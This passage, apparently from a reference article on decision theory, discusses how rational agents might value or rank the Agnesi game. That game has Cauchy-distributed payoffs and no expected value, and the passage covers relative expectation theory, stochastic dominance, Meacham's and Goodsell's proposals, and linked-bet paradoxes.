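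This approach rejects the original set-up, in which the payoffs are already utilities. Sprenger and Heesen accept that it may seem to miss the point of the paradox, but they doubt that rational choice can be discussed consistently with unbounded utilities. They also borrow an argument from the economist Robert Aumann. If utility is unbounded, some outcome is so good that an agent should give up a long and happy life for a minuscule chance of it, and Aumann thought that no rational agent would accept that trade.

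Goodsell acknowledges this consequence, but thinks the philosophical problems with bounding utility are serious enough to make the complications of unbounded utility seem more acceptable. He also describes a less drastic restriction, which puts no limit on how good an outcome can be but rules out any single gamble with unbounded payoffs. This would exclude the Agnesi game from decision theory.

Applying a function such as arctan to payoffs that are already utilities would change the values of ordinary gambles too. A fifty-fifty chance of 0 or 2 units has an expected utility of 1, but averaging the arctangents and converting back gives 0.62. Gray and Vogt point out that only a straight-line function reproduces the ordinary mean whenever that mean exists, and a straight-line function still leaves the Agnesi game without an expected value.

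## Can the game be ranked against other options?

An agent may be able to rank the Agnesi game against other options even if it has no value of its own, as with the Altadena and Pasadena games. Colyvan turned this idea into a rule in 2008. His relative expectation theory compares options A and B by adding up the differences between their utilities in each state of the world s, weighted by the state's probability:

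Σ P(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]

A is better if the total is positive, worse if it is negative, and equally good if it is zero. As with expected utility, the total must be the same whatever order the terms are added in. For a spinner, the states are the angles at which the pointer can stop, and an integral replaces the sum.

### Comparing payoffs spin by spin

Suppose a player can choose between the Agnesi game and the same spin with a bonus of 1. The version with the bonus pays 1 more wherever the pointer stops, so the expected difference is 1 and that version is better. The rule also applies when a change raises some payoffs and lowers others. Suppose the organisers add 3 to every payoff between 0 and 1 and subtract 2 from every payoff between −1 and 0. Each change applies with probability 1/4, so the expected difference is 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4. The changed game is therefore better, although it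 pays less on a quarter of all spins.

If the alternative is a sure payoff of c, the difference is an Agnesi payoff minus c. Subtracting c moves the centre of the distribution to −c but doesn't change its shape, so the difference has no expectation for any value of c. The theory therefore cannot rank the game against any sure payoff, and neither can expected utility.

The theory also fails if the bonus comes with a second, independent spinner. Reversing the sign of an Agnesi payoff does not change its distribution, so the difference between the two spinners' payoffs, including the bonus, has the same distribution as 1 plus the sum of two independent plays. Its curve is centred at 1 and twice as wide as the original, and it has no expectation. Even with the bonus, the second spinner pays less than the first about 35% of the time. The theory also cannot rank the game against its mirror image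 on the same spin, because the two payoffs differ by twice an Agnesi payoff, which has no expectation either.

Meacham describes the same pattern in the coin games. He finds it implausible that the theory ranks Altadena above Pasadena when both use the same coin but does not rank them when each has its own. Its failure to rank Pasadena against a sure payoff worries him less, because the right answer is not obvious. He also points out that the theory applies only when the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Suppose a friend will toss a coin biased in your favour if he hears that you took the larger of two bets. The larger bet has the higher expected utility, but relative expectation theory does not apply.

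Colyvan and Hájek (2016), in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that the theory solves only some of the problems, and that the same is true of Bartha's rival theory. One remedy they suggest for options with different states is to match states that have equal probabilities, such as heads on a coin and an even number on a die. Meacham objects that a tiny change in a coin's bias would leave nothing to match. For two Agnesi spinners, the remedy allows too many matches, because every exact angle has probability zero and so any angle on one spinner can be matched with any angle on the other.

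### Comparing the chances of each payoff

Stochastic dominance avoids the problem of matching states, because it depends only on the chances of reaching each level of payoff.

| Payoff of at least | Agnesi game | Second spinner plus 1 | Sure payoff of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 96.8% | 97.1% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 7.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 0% |

The second spinner with its bonus gives a better chance of reaching every payoff level, so it dominates the plain game. A sure payoff of 5 gives a better chance of reaching any level up to 5 but no chance of reaching a higher one, so neither it nor the game dominates the other. The same is true of every other sure payoff.

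*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) defends stochastic dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, on which an option is permissible if and only if no alternative dominates it. Tarsney argues that nobody could have a good reason to choose a dominated option, because the alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of value. But as a complete theory, dominance is very permissive, since it allows a player to pay a million units for one Agnesi game or to pay a million to avoid it.

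Tarsney replies that dominance can rank more options once we include uncertainty about the rest of an agent's life or the world. In one example, Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, must choose once between 100 happy years for sure and a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates. He then learns that a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from the Agnesi distribution stretched by a factor of 10,000. The gamble now dominates. For example, it gives him a 50.16% chance of ending with at least 100 years, compared with 50% for the safe option.

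This works because the stretched curve is almost flat over 1,500 years. Adding v years to the total raises the chance of reaching any given level by roughly v times the height of the curve there. The option with the larger average addition therefore gives the better chance, and the gamble adds 150 years on average. With an unstretched Agnesi spin in the box, the gamble would give him only about a 10% chance of at least 100 years. Relative expectation theory also favours the gamble, by 50 years, because the box adds the same amount to both options and cancels out.

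The box makes the expected utility of both options undefined, but it helps rank them by dominance. It does not help rank an Agnesi game against a sure payoff, because adding an independent Agnesi game to the box's contents makes both very good and very bad totals more likely.

### Lining up the payoffs from worst to best

Meacham combines Colyvan's use of payoff differences with the principle that only the chances of each payoff matter. His difference minimizing theory orders each option's payoffs from worst to best, then compares the options at the same percentile instead of in the same state. In effect, it treats two separate spinners as if they always stopped at the same angle. If u_A(p) and u_B(p) are the payoffs of options A and B at percentile p, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, A's advantage over B is the integral of u_A(p) − u_B(p) from 0 to 1.

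The Agnesi game pays tan(π(p − ½)) at percentile p. A second spinner with a bonus pays 1 more at every percentile, so it is better by 1. When the game is compared with a sure payoff, the differences still have no ordinary integral. For this case, Meacham borrows Easwaran's principal values and cuts off the differences symmetrically, which makes the game better than any sure loss and worse than any sure gain. He finds this step plausible but acknowledges that it is hard to give a principled argument for it, and he reports that Easwaran is agnostic about it for that reason. Readers who doubt this step can still accept the rest of the theory.

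Meacham states his theory for countably many states. His main formula for such cases divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals on which both payoffs are constant, and the Agnesi game has no such intervals. But he also gives the integral above, which applies unchanged to a continuous game.

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine relative expectations with weak expectations, also for payoffs that can be listed. Extending their theory to the Agnesi game would add little, because when the difference between two options has the shape of the Agnesi curve, it has no weak expectation either. They also reject stochastic dominance, so they could not use it to rank the second spinner.

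| Compared with the plain Agnesi game | Same spin plus 1 | Second spinner plus 1 | Sure payoff of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expectation theory | Better | No ranking | No ranking |
| Vallentyne and Lauwers, extended | Better | No ranking | No ranking |
| Stochastic dominance | Better | Better | No ranking |
| Meacham, without principal values | Better | Better | No ranking |
| Meacham, with principal values | Better | Better | Better if c is above 0, worse if below |

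### An argument that the game is worth exactly 0

Only the last of these theories assigns the game a price, and it does so by assuming a symmetric cut-off. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell reaches the same price without a cut-off. His main new principle is that if one gamble is better than another, the ranking reverses when every gain in both gambles becomes an equal loss and every loss becomes an equal gain.

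Suppose the Agnesi game is better than a sure 0. Then the reversed game must be worse than a sure 0. But the two games have the same distribution, so the original would be both better and worse than 0, which is impossible. Supposing that the game is worse than 0 leads to the same contradiction. If all gambles are comparable, the game and a sure 0 must therefore be equally good. Goodsell also holds that adding the same amount to every outcome of two gambles preserves their ranking, so the game with a bonus of c is worth exactly c.

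The earlier symmetry argument assumed that the game has a value, while this one assumes that it can be ranked against other options. This argument also gives a reason to reject lopsided cut-offs. A rule that counts only payoffs from −t to 2t values both the game and its reversal at 0.22, although reversing the game should change the sign of its value.

The two symmetry principles also have consequences for asymmetric gambles. For example, the alternating St Petersburg game gives a half chance of −2 and a half chance of the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. If its value is v, then v = ½(−2) + ½(−2v), so v = −½. By adding a continuity axiom, Goodsell also derives relative expectation theory and a value of ln 2 for the Pasadena game. Bartha's game with the changing coin, which has no weak expectation, also has a value of ln 2.

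A critic can reject comparability, as Vallentyne and Lauwers do for a symmetric gamble and its mirror image. Without comparability, the argument shows only that the Agnesi game is neither better nor worse than 0. Goodsell proves that his axioms are consistent, but the proof relies on Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that a complete ranking exists but does not construct one. He notes that, according to Lauwers, anyone who requires mathematical objects to be constructible cannot accept comparability together with the other axioms.

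One can also deny that a gamble is just a probability distribution, since the argument needs the game and its reversal to count as the same gamble. The reversal principle can also be disputed, because Goodsell shows that his other axioms neither imply nor refute it. Some critics rule out the game by rejecting unbounded utility. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that the preferences behind the St Petersburg paradox violate infinite versions of standard axioms.

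Comparability seems the weakest of these premises. People who believe the game has no value are likely to believe that it cannot be ranked against 0, so they have little reason to accept comparability.

### Several bets at once

Valuing the Agnesi game at 0 also has an odd consequence for an agent who holds more than one bet. Expected utilities add up, so three bets that each have an expected utility of 0 have a combined expected utility of 0, even if their outcomes depend on one another. But three Agnesi games, each valued at 0, can be linked so that their total is always the same positive amount. Puccetti, Rigo and colleagues (2017), in *Centers of probability measures without the mean*, prove that n Agnesi games can be linked so that their total is always C if and only if C lies between −n ln(n − 1)/π and n ln(n − 1)/π.

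If two bets always add up to the same total, that total must be 0. With three bets, the guaranteed total can be as high as 3(ln 2)/π, or about 0.66, even though each bet is worth 0 on its own. With 25 bets, it can be just over 25, more than one unit per bet.

Three bets can have a fixed total because of the shape of the curve's tails. In a simplified version, two of the bets in each round pay t less than some number c and the third pays 2t more than c, so the total is always 3c. Chance decides both t and which bet wins. Each bet loses twice as often as it wins, which fits the Agnesi curve because, for large t, a loss beyond t is about twice as likely as a gain beyond 2t. The full proof adjusts the pattern for moderate payoffs. The largest c that works is (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22, which is also the limit, as t grows, of the sum of payoffs from −t to 2t weighted by their probabilities.

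Choosing another value for the game would not help. A bet on a spin and the opposite bet on the same spin always total 0, so if values add up, the game must be worth 0. But the three linked bets would require it to be worth 0.22, and the reverse of those bets would require −0.22. Even two bets can break the rule that values add up. Any two of the three linked bets together pay 0.66 minus what the third pays, so the pair is equivalent to an Agnesi game with a bonus of 0.66. On Goodsell's principles the pair is worth 0.66, although each bet in it is worth 0.

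Weak expectations do not have this defect. If several bets each have a weak expectation, each bet's average payoff over many rounds settles at that value, so the average total settles at the sum of those values, however the bets are linked. Puccetti and colleagues prove a related result, that linked bets with thin tails can have only one constant total. This is a reason to trust the value of 0.69 for the Pasadena game more than the value of 0 for the Agnesi game.

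Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had used a similar failure in 2009 to argue against Stochastic Equivalence. In a version Meacham gives, a St Petersburg game W pays 1, 2, 4, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... The payoffs of two variants depend on one more coin toss. On heads, the first pays 2W and the second pays 1, and on tails the payoffs are swapped. Each variant has the same distribution as W, but together they always pay 2W + 1.

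By Stochastic Equivalence, an agent has no preference between W and either variant. The argument assumes that if she has no preference between two options, she also has no preference between nothing and a swap of one for the other. One such swap gives her the first variant in exchange for W, and another gives her W in exchange for the second variant. She has no preference between either swap and nothing, so if lack of preference is transitive, she has none between the two swaps. By the same assumption about swaps, she then has no preference between nothing and the difference between the two swaps, which is a sure gain of 1.

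Meacham keeps Stochastic Equivalence and denies that lack of preference is transitive. An agent may be unable to rank either of two swaps against nothing and still clearly prefer the slightly better one. This reply is convincing for the St Petersburg case, where his theory does not rank the swaps against nothing.

The three Agnesi bets are harder for him. The first bet and the reversal of the second have the same distribution, so his theory treats them as equally good. Giving up the reversal of the second bet to get the first pays the sum of the two bets, which is an Agnesi game with a bonus of 0.66. If he uses principal values, his theory ranks this swap above getting nothing, so he must also reject the assumption about swaps. Without principal values, his theory does not rank the swap against getting nothing, and his original reply still works.

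An agent can lose money by ignoring these links. Suppose a trader offers her three Agnesi bets that always total −0.66, plus an extra 0.1 for each bet she takes. If she values each bet separately at 0, she accepts all three and loses 0.36 for certain. She can avoid this loss by considering everything she holds, in which case she takes the first bet but refuses the second, because the first two together are an Agnesi game with a penalty of 0.66.

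That precaution does not protect her from the Dutch book based on McCutcheon's observation, in which she holds only one game. Before the spin, she prefers the game to a sure −0.5, but whichever group of payoffs the trader then reveals, she prefers the sure −0.5. This violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which says that an option preferred in every case should be preferred overall, even when there are infinitely many cases.

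McCutcheon responds by defending a variant of relative expectation theory that never ranks one gamble above another with the same distribution. This variant compares gambles without giving each a value, so there are no values that could fail to add up. But a player who can buy the Agnesi game at a fixed price needs to compare it with a sure payoff. In a later version of the paper, McCutcheon argues that such a player may still be able to put upper and lower bounds on the game's expected value, even though the organisers advertise it as having none. To do so, the player must give some probability to the theory that a single limit applies to the utility of all possible gambles, and assume that the utility that can accrue in a given time is limited.
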